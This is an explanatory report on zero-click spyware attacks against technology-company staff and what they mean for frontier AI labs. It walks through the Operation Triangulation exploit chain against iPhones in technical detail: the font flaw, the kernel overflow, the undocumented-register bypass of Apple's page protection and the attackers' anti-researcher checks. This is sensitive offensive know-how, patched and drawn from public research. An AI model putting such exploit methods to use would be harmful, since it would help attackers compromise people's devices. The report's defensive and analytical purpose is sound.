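# Zero-click phone attacks on technology company staff, and what they mean for frontier AI labs

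## What a zero-click attack is, and why states aim at technical staff

A zero-click attack takes over a phone or computer without its owner tapping a link, opening a file, typing a password or doing anything else. The attacker only has to get the device to receive some data, and a phone number or account name is often enough to do that. Public cases on phones go back to 2018, according to CERT-FR's *Mobile Phones Threat Landscape Since 2015* (2025), a survey by the incident-response team of ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. Many known targets are journalists, activists and officials, but some work for technology companies. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, disclosed in June 2023 that it had found a zero-click attack on its own employees' iPhones, which it named Operation Triangulation. That case matters to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because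 their staff use iPhones too.

### How a message takes over a phone

When a picture arrives through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, a program called a decoder has to turn the compressed file into an image before the phone can show a thumbnail. Reading a file to work out its structure is called parsing, and the phone does it as soon as the message comes in, "before anything is even displayed on the phone", according to CERT-FR. A stranger can therefore choose the input to complicated software on someone else's phone.

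If the decoder contains a mistake, an attacker can build a picture that takes advantage of it. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025), from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, analyzes one such file. NSO Group is the Israeli company that sells the Pegasus spyware. The file made the decoder set aside a table of 12,288 bytes and then write a four-byte number 88 bytes past the table's end, overwriting whatever was stored there. The decoder then rejected the picture as faulty, but the number stayed in memory. An attacker starts with a small overwrite like this and works towards running his own instructions on the phone. An exploit is a file or program that uses a flaw in this way, and a zero-click exploit works without the owner doing anything.

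An earlier NSO exploit, FORCEDENTRY, was more elaborate. Willison's *A deep dive into an NSO zero-click iMessage exploit* explains that iMessage passed incoming image bytes to a set of software libraries to identify their format. One library could read PDF files, including those that used JBIG2, an old compression method for scanned pages. JBIG2 lets a file change single black and white pixels by logical rules, which can express any computation, and NSO used them to build what was in effect a small working computer inside the "picture".

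At this point the attacker still controls only one program. Phones run each app in a sandbox, which limits the app to its own data and little else. To reach the microphone, the photographs and the messages in other apps, the attacker must break out of the sandbox and then take over the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and what every app may do. Each step usually requires a separate flaw. A series of exploits run in sequence, each giving more control than the last, is called an exploit chain.

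The attacker completes the chain by installing an implant, the spyware that collects the data. The implant contacts a command server, a computer the attacker controls, to fetch orders and deliver what it has gathered. Many implants run only in the phone's working memory, so a restart wipes them and the attacker has to infect the phone again, but this also leaves investigators very little to find. CERT-FR adds that recent versions of Pegasus hide their traffic inside iMessage.

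Even a fully updated phone can be open to a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the maker has a fix for it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to deal with the flaw. A zero-day is not necessarily zero-click, since plenty work only if somebody taps a link, and a zero-click exploit can rely on an old flaw that the owner never patched. Prompt updates deal with old flaws, but they can't fix a zero-day until the maker learns of it. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered FORCEDENTRY while analysing a Saudi activist's phone, and published its findings that September. It believed that NSO had been using the exploit since at least February, which would mean that the newest iPhones with the newest software were open to it for about seven months.

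### Who makes the tools, and what the target has to do

Some states build their phone exploits themselves or through national contractors who supply nobody else. CERT-FR names China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates as examples. Others buy mercenary spyware, which private companies develop and sell to governments. These companies include NSO and Intellexa, the consortium behind the Predator spyware. Brokers also deal in single zero-days. Commercial tools are not necessarily less sophisticated than those states build. Project Zero's researchers put NSO's FORCEDENTRY exploit on a par with the work of elite state spies, according to Engadget's *Researchers call NSO zero-click iPhone exploit 'incredible and terrifying'*. A state that uses a commercial tool may also have its own, since CERT-FR notes that some capable states buy spyware to make an operation harder to trace back to them.

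A one-click attack works only if the target taps a link or opens a file, which a careful person may decline to do. NSO's earlier exploit worked this way, and the company has continued to sell both one-click and zero-click attacks. The customer's choice depends on their resources and the target's location.

Some methods fall between the two. A malicious web page still infects the phone, but the attacker makes the phone load it, so even a careful person has no chance to refuse. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intellexa has several ways of opening a malicious link without a tap from the target. CERT-FR describes one of Predator's routes, in which equipment inside a local internet provider's network intercepts the phone's ordinary browsing and redirects it. ANSSI itself observed a government customer deploying Pegasus this way in the customer's own country in 2020, with the provider's active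 help. The newest route is advertising. An October 2026 entry on Citizen Lab's *Targeted Surveillance* page gives what the group calls the first public confirmation of zero-click mercenary spyware delivered through targeted ads, in this case to devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

CERT-FR and Citizen Lab both count these attacks as zero-click, though the label is partly a matter of taste because the phone's owner may well have been browsing at the time. Under either label, training staff not to tap on strange links does not help. Redirecting traffic inside a provider's network requires the provider's cooperation or a break-in there, and a government can get either far more easily at home than abroad. An exploit that arrives by message works across borders, so it is the more relevant method for a foreign state interested in a company's engineers.

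### What an attack costs

Public prices for exploits are rough. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* gives $100,000 to $300,000 for a reliable Chrome exploit that also escapes the browser's sandbox, and cites the broker Zerodium's 2019 offer of millions for a full zero-click chain against an iPhone or Android phone. An exploit stops working on updated phones once someone discovers it and the maker fixes the flaw.

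These sums put off most criminals, but they are less of an obstacle to a state that already owns a chain, because it does not pay for the chain again with each target. A study by RAND (2024), the American research institute, on protecting AI models from theft says that for an attacker with existing capabilities, one more operation costs much less than building the tools. Each further use does carry some risk of discovery.

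RAND's researchers sort attackers into five classes by resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 study, uses the same classes. The fourth class is a standard operation by a leading state, in which about 100 specialists work for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. The most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. The fifth class covers a state's few top priorities, with budgets of up to $1 billion each. A zero-click chain at the 2019 price fits within the $10 million budget.

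### Why technical staff are worth it

States target engineers at AI labs and security companies for what they know, what they can log in to, and whom they talk to, though these engineers are seldom famous and hold no public office.

Knowledge is the most direct of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable insights are small enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at the workshop behind the study pointed out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A stolen insight is worth little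 without the chips and engineers to use it, but a state with a serious AI programme has both. A phone is a close to ideal target for such a state, because it carries messages and calls and its microphone can pick up conversations nearby.

Researchers at security companies know of flaws that nobody has fixed yet and of spying campaigns that they have not yet made public. A state running one of these campaigns would have an obvious reason to spy on the researchers.

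Employees' phones are also attractive targets because they may give attackers a way into the company's systems. Employees use them to approve logins, receive one-time codes and read work email. Criminals already exploit this connection by simpler means. Since 2023, the criminal group Scattered Spider has tricked employees by text message and phone call into giving up their login codes, and has used the codes to steal data and spread ransomware. However, CERT-FR writes that ANSSI has yet to see a case in which someone hacked a phone specifically to get into a desktop environment afterwards. This evidence is serious but limited, because ANSSI sees only part of what happens and implants that vanish on restart leave few traces. The idea that attackers go from an employee's phone to the employer's servers is so far supported more by reasoning than by public cases.

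Technical staff's contacts are another reason to target them. An implant on one phone records both sides of every call, including the voices of people whose own phones the attacker can't reach. Researchers at frontier labs form a small community, and a junior researcher may talk daily with someone who has far more access. For similar reasons, CERT-FR's list of likely spyware targets includes people close to the main targets.

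Over three years, ANSSI handled several cases in which spyware had infected the phones of senior officials or of executives in strategic industries. These cases are evidence that states target company staff, but the staff involved were executives rather than engineers. Most of the phones were personal, so an employer's rules for work phones would not have covered them. The public record is also certainly incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a reason to expect more cases than the public record shows, but outsiders cannot check the experts' claim.

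The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence as the main danger to a lab's secrets, meaning bribery, blackmail, planted job candidates and friendly questions at conferences. Phones appear much further down their catalogue, among the devices near sensitive work whose cameras and microphones an attacker could turn on.

### Model weights

The asset that labs guard most closely is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They hold everything the model has learned. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

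Using stolen weights is cheap by comparison. According to RAND, besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The architecture is hard to keep secret, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A state might want that to catch up with a rival's industry, or to use capabilities the developer refuses to offer the public, for instance in hacking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights let a thief use one model immediately, whereas an insight can improve every model he builds from then on.

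Weights and insights also leak differently. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and even at the second of the five security levels in RAND's scheme, they stay on servers and never reach a laptop or phone. A hacked phone may help an attacker get to the weights by impersonating someone with access to those servers, but it may be all the attacker needs to steal insights.

### The assumption under test

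Companies commonly issue phones through mobile device management, software that lets an employer enforce encryption and updates and wipe a lost device. The scheme of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describes what each level of protection would take, without telling labs which to choose. It introduces managed devices at level 2, which is meant to protect against professional but opportunistic hackers. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states. At that level, phones for sensitive work run in a hardened state such as Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that switches off features often used in attacks. Staff may take only company-managed devices into secure research areas, and may not share insights through any mobile messaging app, even an encrypted one. Zero-click attacks become a realistic threat at this level, yet the scheme still allows managed phones in the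 room. CERT-FR is stricter, advising people to put their phones in another room before they discuss anything sensitive, with no exception for managed phones.

"Can we trust the phone?" is thus too coarse a question. The assumption contains three claims, which can fail separately. An updated and managed phone can be trusted:

- **(a) to carry confidential conversation.** Encryption protects a message between two phones, but each phone has to decrypt it for its owner to read, and an implant can read it there too.
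- **(b) to prove who its owner is.** The claim fails if an attacker who controls the phone can approve a login, read a one-time code, or copy a session token, the stored proof of a completed login that lets its holder act as the user.
- **(c) to be present in the room during sensitive work.** Here the phone need not hold any secret or open any account. A working microphone is enough, and it picks up colleagues who left their own phones outside.

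An implant with control of the kernel could threaten all three at once, but the remedies have little in common. A lab can move its logins to a separate physical key and still let staff discuss work by phone, or ban phones from meetings and still accept them as proof of identity.

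## How Operation Triangulation took over an iPhone

The attackers behind Operation Triangulation gained control of the kernel on Kaspersky employees' iPhones by sending messages that the owners never saw. Kaspersky's researchers spent months recovering the stages of the attack, and Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) presented the complete chain at a hacker congress in Hamburg that December. It used four zero-days, and the three researchers called it the most sophisticated chain they had ever seen. They had already reported more than thirty zero-days that attackers were using against Adobe, Apple, Google and Microsoft products, so their comparison drew on wide experience, but they were hardly neutral about an attack on their own colleagues. Apple has fixed all four flaws and credited Kaspersky's researchers for each, which confirms that the flaws were real, but Kaspersky is the main source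 for how the attackers combined them.

### From an unseen message to running code

At the start, the attackers had no control over the phone. They had 40 Apple accounts to send messages from, and their code contained a list of these accounts in scrambled form. Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist, published the addresses its researchers were able to unscramble, including "sasquatchdreams" and "nonbaguette".

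The iMessage app opened the attachment without showing the owner anything. Kaspersky's Securelist post about the investigation identifies the attachment as a .watchface file, the format Apple Watch owners use to share watch face designs, but in a reply to a reader Kaspersky calls the malicious file a PDF. The most likely explanation seems to be that the .watchface file contained the PDF, which would make both descriptions correct.

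The first flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2023-41990, was in the code that reads fonts. A font in the common TrueType format contains small programs that fit each letter to the pixels of the screen. The attackers got in through one of the instructions available to these programs, ADJUST, which worked only in Apple's software and appeared in no public documentation. The security researcher Suiche used leaked source code to trace it to 1991, some 16 years before the iPhone. Its purpose then was to support Kanji, the Chinese characters in written Japanese.

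The attackers could now run their own instructions, but only inside the process handling the attachment. They also couldn't just send a program, because an iPhone only runs code that Apple has approved. So they began by stringing together short fragments of Apple's code already in memory, a technique known as return-oriented programming. They wrote the next few stages in a query language that Apple gives app developers for searching and filtering data. These stages altered JavaScriptCore, Apple's engine for running the web programming language JavaScript, and then used it to run the main part of the exploit.

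The main part was a JavaScript program of about 11,000 lines, which the attackers had scrambled to make it unreadable and compact. They probably used JavaScript because the phone treats a script as data for an engine it already trusts, so the script needs no approval of its own. Most of the code was for finding and changing things in memory. The script used a debugging feature in the engine to reach the engine's own memory and call operating system functions, which a script on a web page can't normally do. It also included a way round pointer authentication, a protection on newer iPhones that attaches a cryptographic code to memory addresses so that the processor can detect tampering. Even so, the attackers were confined to one process.

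### From one process to the whole phone

A program gets more memory through a system call, a fixed form of request that the kernel checks before granting. The second flaw, CVE-2023-32434, was an integer overflow in two of the calls that handle such requests. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number that grows too large starts again from zero, just as a three-digit counter at 999 shows 004 after five more steps. In a request for memory, an overflow can make an enormous region look small enough to allow. That is how such flaws generally work; for this one, Larin and colleagues gave only the result in the article they published alongside their Hamburg talk, and promised the details in later articles. The script could then read and change the phone's entire physical memory, including the kernel's, while running as an ordinary program.

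On recent iPhones, this did not yet give the attackers full control. A hardware-backed safeguard called the Page Protection Layer (PPL) is meant to protect the most sensitive parts of kernel memory even from someone who can write to the rest of the kernel. The attackers bypassed it by using undocumented hardware registers in Apple's chips to write to the protected memory, a weakness Apple lists as CVE-2023-38606. They used this bypass mainly to change page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can access. The exploit had separate settings for five generations of chip, the A12 to the A16, which covers iPhones from the XS of 2018 to the 14 Pro of 2022.

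The attackers now had complete control of the phone and could have started their spyware at once. The sequence was fast. In a log from 13 September 2022 that Securelist published, a process running suspicious network code appears about one minute after the phone's message-transfer process.

### Why the attackers broke in twice

The attackers used their control for two smaller jobs instead of starting the spyware. They launched an iMessage background process and injected code that deleted the traces of the attack. They also opened Safari, Apple's browser, in an invisible mode and sent it to their own web page, using a different address for each target.

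This page ran a script that Kaspersky named the JavaScript Validator. The script tried calculations such as the square root of minus one and checked for particular browser features. It also invisibly drew a yellow triangle on a pink background and added up the pixel values. Different graphics hardware and software draw the same shape with tiny differences, so the total helps to identify the device. (Kaspersky named the operation after this triangle.) The script encrypted its findings and sent them to the attackers' server, which either returned the next stage or sent nothing.

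A phone that passed received an exploit for a third software flaw, CVE-2023-32435, in WebKit, the part of Safari that displays web pages. This again gave the attackers control of only one process, the browser, so they had to gain wider control of the phone again. They used the same kernel flaw and hardware bypass, but with a new exploit. Larin and colleagues found that the two kernel exploits shared almost no code except in certain parts that dealt with the kernel flaw and the hardware bypass. The second was a compiled program, also very large, with a set of tools that the attackers mostly left unused.

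After gaining full control a second time, the attackers ran another check, the Binary Validator. It deleted crash logs and remaining records of the message, including any that mentioned the 40 sending accounts. It collected the phone number, the Apple ID, the device's serial identifier and lists of installed apps and running processes. It also searched for signs that someone had removed Apple's restrictions (a jailbreak), as researchers often do to examine a phone. The server sent TriangleDB, the implant that did the spying, only after receiving all this information.

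According to Kaspersky's Securelist, the attackers wanted to keep their zero-days and implant off research devices, because a researcher who captured them would report them to Apple. The order of events suggests that the checks could only partly achieve this. The phone had already received the font exploit, the 11,000-line script and the hardware bypass before the hidden web page ran its first test, so the checks could protect only the WebKit exploit, the second kernel exploit and the implant. The attackers relied on deleting the evidence to hide the earlier stages.

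It is harder to explain why the attackers broke in twice, and Larin and colleagues offer no reason. One benefit is that splitting the chain makes it harder to recover in full. In an earlier post on Securelist, Kaspersky's researchers observe that finding one exploit in a chain often does not lead to the others or to the spyware. That is even more likely when the chain is in two halves, with a server in between that can stop the attack. Another possible benefit is that the attackers could replace one half and keep the other. The second half begins with a web page, so it would work with any method of making a phone load that page, including the redirection of browsing described above. If Apple closed the way in through iMessage, the attackers would have needed only a new first half. The differences between the two kernel exploits would fit this explanation, since the exploits could come from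 different teams or different years, but nobody has confirmed it.

The arrangement also had drawbacks. Both halves used the kernel flaw and the hardware bypass, so anyone who captured either half would learn about the flaw and the bypass. Every hidden page load and every check also sent traffic over whatever network the phone was using. The attackers could delete files on the phone, but not another party's record of its connections. Kaspersky kept such a record for its office Wi-Fi, and the investigation began there. An implant has to contact a server anyway, so the checks increased a risk that already existed.

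The attackers went to great lengths to avoid researchers, yet they targeted the staff of a security company. Their checks looked for research equipment, but the phone a researcher carries every day is an ordinary phone, and an AI lab employee's would look just as ordinary. A simulated iPhone would probably have failed the triangle test, and a jailbroken one would probably have failed the check before the implant, so a security team that set out test devices as bait might never have obtained the spyware.

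### Which phones were open, and when Apple closed each flaw

Larin and colleagues write that the attackers designed the chain to work on versions up to iOS 16.2, but the reports of attacks that Apple mentions cover only earlier versions. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 16.5.1 and iPadOS 16.5.1* (2023) mentions a report that attackers may have exploited the kernel flaw on versions before iOS 15.7, and its *About the security content of iOS 16.6 and iPadOS 16.6* (2023) mentions a similar report about the hardware bypass on versions before iOS 15.7.1. The two accounts do not conflict, because Larin and colleagues describe what the code could handle and Apple describes the attacks reported to it. The evidence that the chain could take over a phone running iOS 16.2 therefore comes from the exploit's design, not from a published infection.

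The campaign dates back to 2019, according to The Hacker News (2023). This version of the chain must be newer, because it has settings for the A16 chip, which Apple first sold in September 2022. The attackers evidently updated the chain as new phones came out. It is much less clear how they got into phones in the first years.

Apple closed the four flaws one at a time over six months. These are the dates on which it released each fix to the public:

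| Flaw | What it gave the attackers | Fix on current iPhones | Fix on older iPhones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-41990 (fonts) | First running code, through iMessage | iOS 16.3, 23 January 2023 | iOS 15.7.8, 24 July 2023 |
| CVE-2023-32435 (WebKit) | Running code in Safari, in the second half | iOS 16.4, 27 March 2023 | iOS 15.7.7, 21 June 2023 |
| CVE-2023-32434 (kernel) | Access to all physical memory | iOS 16.5.1, 21 June 2023 | iOS 15.7.7, 21 June 2023 |
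| CVE-2023-38606 (hardware bypass) | Access to protected kernel memory | iOS 16.6, 24 July 2023 | iOS 15.7.8, 24 July 2023 |

No update available before 23 January 2023 fixed any of the four vulnerabilities, so an employee who installed every update on the day it came out was as exposed as one who was a few months behind. The chain worked only up to iOS 16.2 because the next version included the first fix, which closed the vulnerability the attackers used to get in.

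The notice that Apple (2023) sent out with iOS 16.3 did not mention the font flaw. Its alphabetical list of fixes goes straight from AppleMobileFileIntegrity to ImageIO, with no entry for fonts. Apple's statement that iOS 16.3 fixed the flaw appears in NIST's *CVE-2023-41990* (2023), a record in the US government's database of flaws, in a description dated that September. Apple also left the WebKit flaw out of its notes at first. *About the security content of iOS 16.4 and iPadOS 16.4* (2023) now includes it, but Apple added the entry on 21 June, almost three months after the release. Apple may have had good reasons, since attackers can also learn from a published entry where to look. But a company that reads the notes to decide which updates are urgent would have seen no sign of either flaw when the fixes came out.

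Older phones got the fixes later. Apple was still releasing iOS 15 security updates for models such as the iPhone 7. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 15.7.8 and iPadOS 15.7.8* (2023) shows that these phones got the font fix on 24 July, six months after newer phones. They got the WebKit fix in iOS 15.7.7, which Apple (2023) released on 21 June, twelve weeks after iOS 16.4. A management system that only checks whether a phone has the latest update for its model would have passed these phones throughout.

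Newer phones were also still at risk in January. From iOS 16.3 on, the attackers could no longer get in through the font instruction, but the kernel flaw still worked on fully updated phones until 21 June and the hardware bypass until 24 July. Kaspersky made the operation public at the start of June. Until 21 June, an attacker who knew both flaws and had some other way of running code on an iPhone could have taken over a fully updated phone. According to Kaspersky, the four flaws between them also affected Macs, Apple TV and Apple Watch. The Binary Validator contained versions of its checks for Macs, though Kaspersky had found no sign of the attack on a Mac when it published its analysis.

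## How undocumented chip registers defeated Apple's memory protection

Kaspersky's researchers could not fully explain CVE-2023-38606, the hardware bypass of the iPhone's memory protection. The bypass relies on undocumented registers that Apple's own software does not seem to use.

### What the Page Protection Layer guards

Programs on an iPhone use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables. Memory is divided into pages, which are 16 KB each on recent iPhones. Each entry in a page table gives the physical location of one page and its permissions, which determine whether a program may read the page, write to it or run it as code. Someone who can edit page tables can make another app's memory appear inside their own program, or turn a page of data into a page of code.

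On most computers the kernel edits the page tables, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can edit them too. Apple changed this in 2018 with the A12 chip and the Page Protection Layer (PPL). Apple published so little about PPL that Levin (2019) wrote *Explaining Apple's Page Protection Layer in A12 CPUs* to teach readers how to reverse-engineer it.

Azad (2020), then at Google's Project Zero, describes PPL as a "kernel inside the kernel". The ordinary kernel can read the page tables but can't write to them or run the code that edits them. To change an entry, it has to call one of a limited set of PPL routines, much as an app has to request memory from the kernel. According to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, this should prevent anyone from altering an app's code after the phone has checked its signature, even if the kernel is compromised. The kernel's own code has a separate safeguard.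 Once the phone has started, the memory controller, which handles traffic to main memory, blocks all writes to the region that holds this code.

An attacker who controls the kernel of such a phone therefore still can't inject code into other processes, or modify the kernel's code or its sensitive data, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Schneier's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*. Azad admired the design but wondered which real attacks it would stop. His doubt was reasonable, because spies mostly want data, and control of the kernel already gives access to a lot of it. The developers of the Triangulation exploit evidently found PPL enough of an obstacle to build a way round it, which partly answers his question.

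### How the exploit wrote past the protection

A processor controls other parts of the chip, such as the graphics unit, through registers, which are small storage cells for settings and commands. Apple's chips give these registers physical addresses, as if they were ordinary memory, so engineers call them memory-mapped registers. Writing a number to one of these addresses can switch a component on or start an operation.

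The kernel flaw had already given the attackers' script access to physical addresses, and until Apple's fix, nothing stopped the script from writing to the registers the attackers needed.

Larin and colleagues published a reconstruction of the code. The exploit first identified the chip and made sure the graphics coprocessor, a small processor that serves the graphics unit, had power. It then halted the coprocessor and switched on the hidden feature. It calculated a short check value for each half of the 64 bytes to be written. It put part of the destination address in one register and wrote to another register nine times. The first eight writes delivered the data, eight bytes at a time. The ninth delivered the rest of the address and both check values. The hardware then wrote the block to its destination, and the exploit restored the old settings and let the coprocessor run again.

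The data reached the page tables without a PPL routine or an ordinary processor write, so the restrictions did not apply.

Sixty-four bytes are enough because a page-table entry takes up only eight. In his own attack on PPL, Azad inserted a single entry that made the page table containing it writable, which let him edit that table freely.

### How Larin identified the registers

Boris Larin began with the device tree, a file in the phone's firmware (the software that comes with the hardware) that lists the address ranges of the chip's components. Most of the registers used in the exploit were not in it. He then searched the device trees of other models and software versions, Apple's public source code, the kernel and its extensions, the program that starts the phone, and the coprocessors' firmware, but found no reference to these addresses.

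Larin then found evidence linking the unknown registers to the graphics coprocessor. Most of their addresses lay between two ranges that the device tree assigns to the coprocessor, and the remaining one was close to those ranges. The register that the exploit wrote to first, which has a different address on each chip, controls power to the graphics unit. When Larin tried to access the unknown registers himself, the graphics coprocessor crashed almost at once, with an error message that identified it.

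Unlike the other unknown registers, one was changed by the exploit only during setup and when finishing. Larin recognised the code that did this because it matched a function in Apple's published kernel source that halts a processor for debugging, using a set of registers called CoreSight. The source describes four neighbouring blocks of these registers, three from the chip designer ARM and one that Apple added for convenience. Larin wrote ARM's unlocking code to the address where he expected it to work, and it did, which confirmed that the graphics coprocessor had these blocks too. The device tree lists the debugging blocks for the main processor's cores but not the coprocessor's.

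This explained how the exploit stopped the coprocessor. The registers that write to memory are in a second region, and Larin could not find out what else that region contains or whether Apple designed it. He found the feature in the A12 to A16 chips and in the M1, which Apple uses in Macs. He ran a tracing tool on macOS, and it recorded no use of the region.

### What Apple changed

Apple could not remove the registers from chips it had already sold, so it blocked access to them in software. The kernel checks a list in the device tree before it lets software reach certain physical addresses, and in iOS 16.6 Apple added both regions to that list. Entries normally have descriptive names, such as the one for PCIe, a standard for connecting components. Larin had hoped the new names would show what the second region was for, but Apple had obscured them.

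In its notice, Apple wrote that an app "may be able to modify sensitive kernel state" and that it had fixed this through "improved state management", but did not mention hardware. When The Record asked Apple about Kaspersky's findings for *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says*, a spokesperson sent the release notes for the fix. The US government's record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2023-38606* (2023), also lists fixes for Apple TV, Apple Watch and three versions of macOS.

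Some phones may have been safe from the bypass before Apple announced the fix on 24 July 2023. After Kaspersky published the details, Lars Fröder, who develops software for removing Apple's restrictions from iPhones, tried to use the bypass himself. According to iDownloadBlog's *Dopamine jailbreak developer says recent PPL bypass won’t support iOS 16.5.1*, he found that it would not work on iOS 16.5.1 with A15 and A16 chips. If he is right, updated phones with those chips were protected from 21 June, about a month earlier than Apple's notice suggests.

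### The secret hash was an error-correcting code

At first, Larin and his colleagues thought the check value was a hash, a short number calculated from the data, in this case using a table of 256 entries. Larin searched for the table in a large collection of programs but didn't find it. He supposed that the hash was there to keep out anyone who didn't know how to calculate it. This made the feature look usable only by people with secret knowledge, and several readers of Schneier's blog concluded that somebody had built it as a backdoor.

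Hector Martin, a hardware hacker known for his work on Linux for Apple's chips, showed that the supposed hash was an error-correcting code. Memory cells occasionally flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back, and this kind of code lets the hardware find and correct the error.

A toy version has four data bits and three check bits. The four data bits have the fixed patterns 011, 101, 110 and 111, in that order. The check value is calculated from the patterns of the data bits that are 1. Each check bit is 1 if an odd number of those patterns have a 1 in its position, and 0 otherwise. In the data 1010, the first and third bits are 1, so the patterns 011 and 110 give the check value 101, which the hardware stores with the data.

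If the fourth bit flips, the data becomes 1011. The hardware calculates the check value again, this time from 011, 110 and 111, and gets 010. The stored value was 101. The two differ in all three columns, which gives 111, the pattern of the fourth bit, so the hardware can flip that bit back. If a check bit had flipped instead, the two values would differ in only one column, and no data bit has a pattern with a single 1.

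The code in Apple's chips works in the same way, with 256 data bits and ten check bits for each half of the 64-byte block. Lamster, Unterguggenberger and colleagues explain in *HashTag* that simple codes of this family quickly correct certain errors but can miss or miscorrect more complicated ones. They are good for repairing accidental errors but would be very poor protection against deliberate tampering.

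An outsider can work out such a code one bit at a time, because each bit contributes the same pattern whatever the other bits are. Martin demonstrated this in a short program he published under his online name, marcan (2024). The program sets a single data bit and tries the 1,024 possible check values until one works, then moves on to the next bit. For all 256 bits, this takes at most 262,144 attempts. The search would take less than half a minute if each attempt takes a tenth of a millisecond, as he assumes, or up to three weeks if each requires a seven-second restart. These timings are estimates, because he ran the program against a simulated chip, but an outsider could still recover the table even if they are far off.

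The code also suggests what the feature was for. Martin describes it as a debugging feature for the level 2 cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor that holds copies of data in current use. To test a cache's error correction, engineers need to store faulty data on purpose. That would explain why the register accepts check values from outside even though the hardware could calculate them itself.

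Larin and colleagues accepted the correction and concluded that the feature writes directly to the cache. This fits Larin's earlier tests, in which he tried to overwrite an instruction in the kernel's code, something the attackers never attempted. He succeeded once, but every other attempt crashed the device. The altered copy probably survived only while it stayed in the cache, because the memory controller would have blocked the write when the hardware tried to copy it back to main memory.

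### How the attackers could have learned of the feature

Martin's demonstration makes experiment a more credible explanation. He is right that nobody needed inside help to obtain the table, but a simulation cannot show that the attackers "most likely did exactly the same thing", as he writes in his comments. His program also starts with the correct registers already known. Larin and colleagues now agree that the attackers could have found the feature by experiment, but they point out that the attackers also had to know that a powerful cache-testing feature existed and that it used this type of code. They also had to know where all the registers were, what each one did and in what order to write to them.

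Some of this is easier than it sounds. The attackers had a kernel exploit, so they could try out registers on an iPhone. From November 2020 they could also buy an M1 Mac and run test code on it without macOS. The unlisted registers are next to listed ones, which is how Larin worked out which component they belong to, and an experimenter could tell from the coprocessor's error messages that he had found a real register. Keeping the exploit working on new chips also took little work. In the published reconstruction, the A16 differs from the A15 only in the location of the power register, which can be read from the device tree, and in the number of address bits.

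Azad looked for a similar shortcut in 2020 and did not find one. He considered having a coprocessor change the protected memory and using hardware addresses to cut power to parts of the chip, but none of his ideas worked, and he eventually broke PPL through an ordinary software bug. His attempt was a side project, though, so it is weak evidence of what a well-funded team could do in a year.

It is unclear when the attackers first had the bypass. Google found an exploit for the same flaw in a kit called Coruna, which Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) identifies as the framework behind Triangulation. Google's list of the kit's contents, reproduced in littlelailo's *Deep dive and technical analysis of the Coruna exploit framework*, gives iOS 14 as the exploit's target. iOS 14 was the current version from September 2020 to September 2021, so the developers may have known about the registers by then.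 They could also have written the exploit later for phones that had not been updated.

In 2019 Larin described how he had taken control of the Blu-ray drives in Sony's PlayStation 3 and 4 through forgotten registers that gave access to the drive's memory. He could see how the registers worked because early firmware used them all the time, and they were still there after Sony stopped using them. He doubts that the same thing happened at Apple, because the graphics coprocessor is fairly new and he found no sign that any released firmware had ever used the feature. But he can't rule out that Apple revealed it by mistake in a firmware or source release and then removed it. Leaked Apple code also circulates, as Suiche's work on the font instruction shows. To rule out a leak, someone would have to check every version of everything Apple has released or had leaked.

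Internal documents would explain the attackers' knowledge of the feature with the fewest assumptions. Whoever designed the feature presumably wrote down how to use it, and a state could have obtained those instructions by hacking a company or recruiting an employee. Daring Fireball's *‘Triangulation’* (2023) quotes Ars Technica's report that few people, if any, knew of the feature outside Apple and suppliers such as ARM. Even so, the theft could have taken place at any of several companies. No evidence of a theft has emerged, but examining the exploit would not reveal one, since code based on a stolen manual can look the same as code based on patient experiment.

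The remaining possibility is that Apple or a supplier deliberately told an intelligence agency about the feature. Russian officials allege that Apple did, which Apple denies. The best technical argument that somebody had designed the feature as a backdoor was its supposed secret key, which is actually an error-correcting code. The feature would also be an inconvenient backdoor, since an attacker can use it only after gaining access to physical memory by other means. A company could still have disclosed the details of an ordinary test feature, but there is no positive evidence that this happened. *Operation Triangulation Details* (Tsai, 2023) quotes the technology writer Nick Heer, who did not think the hardware findings made Apple's involvement any more likely.

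The attackers may well have combined methods. They could have learned from a fragment of documentation or source code that the feature existed and where its registers were, then worked out the rest by experiment. This would have required much less luck than a blind search and much less access than obtaining a complete set of manuals.

### Hardware that outsiders cannot inspect

Bypassing PPL took the developers of the Coruna exploits time and effort. Google's list of those exploits includes five ways around PPL, for different versions between iOS 13 and iOS 17, and the developers had to keep finding new ones as Apple closed the old ones. Larin and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that advanced hardware protections are "useless" against a sophisticated attacker as long as other hardware features can bypass them.

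Their criticism of secrecy is harder to dismiss. Azad could reverse-engineer PPL's software, find a mistake in it and get Apple to fix it, although Apple had published very little about how it worked. He had no comparable way to examine the circuits around it. An outsider can extract and read an iPhone's firmware, but neither the firmware nor the device tree contained any reference to these registers. Larin found them only because he had captured an exploit that used them.

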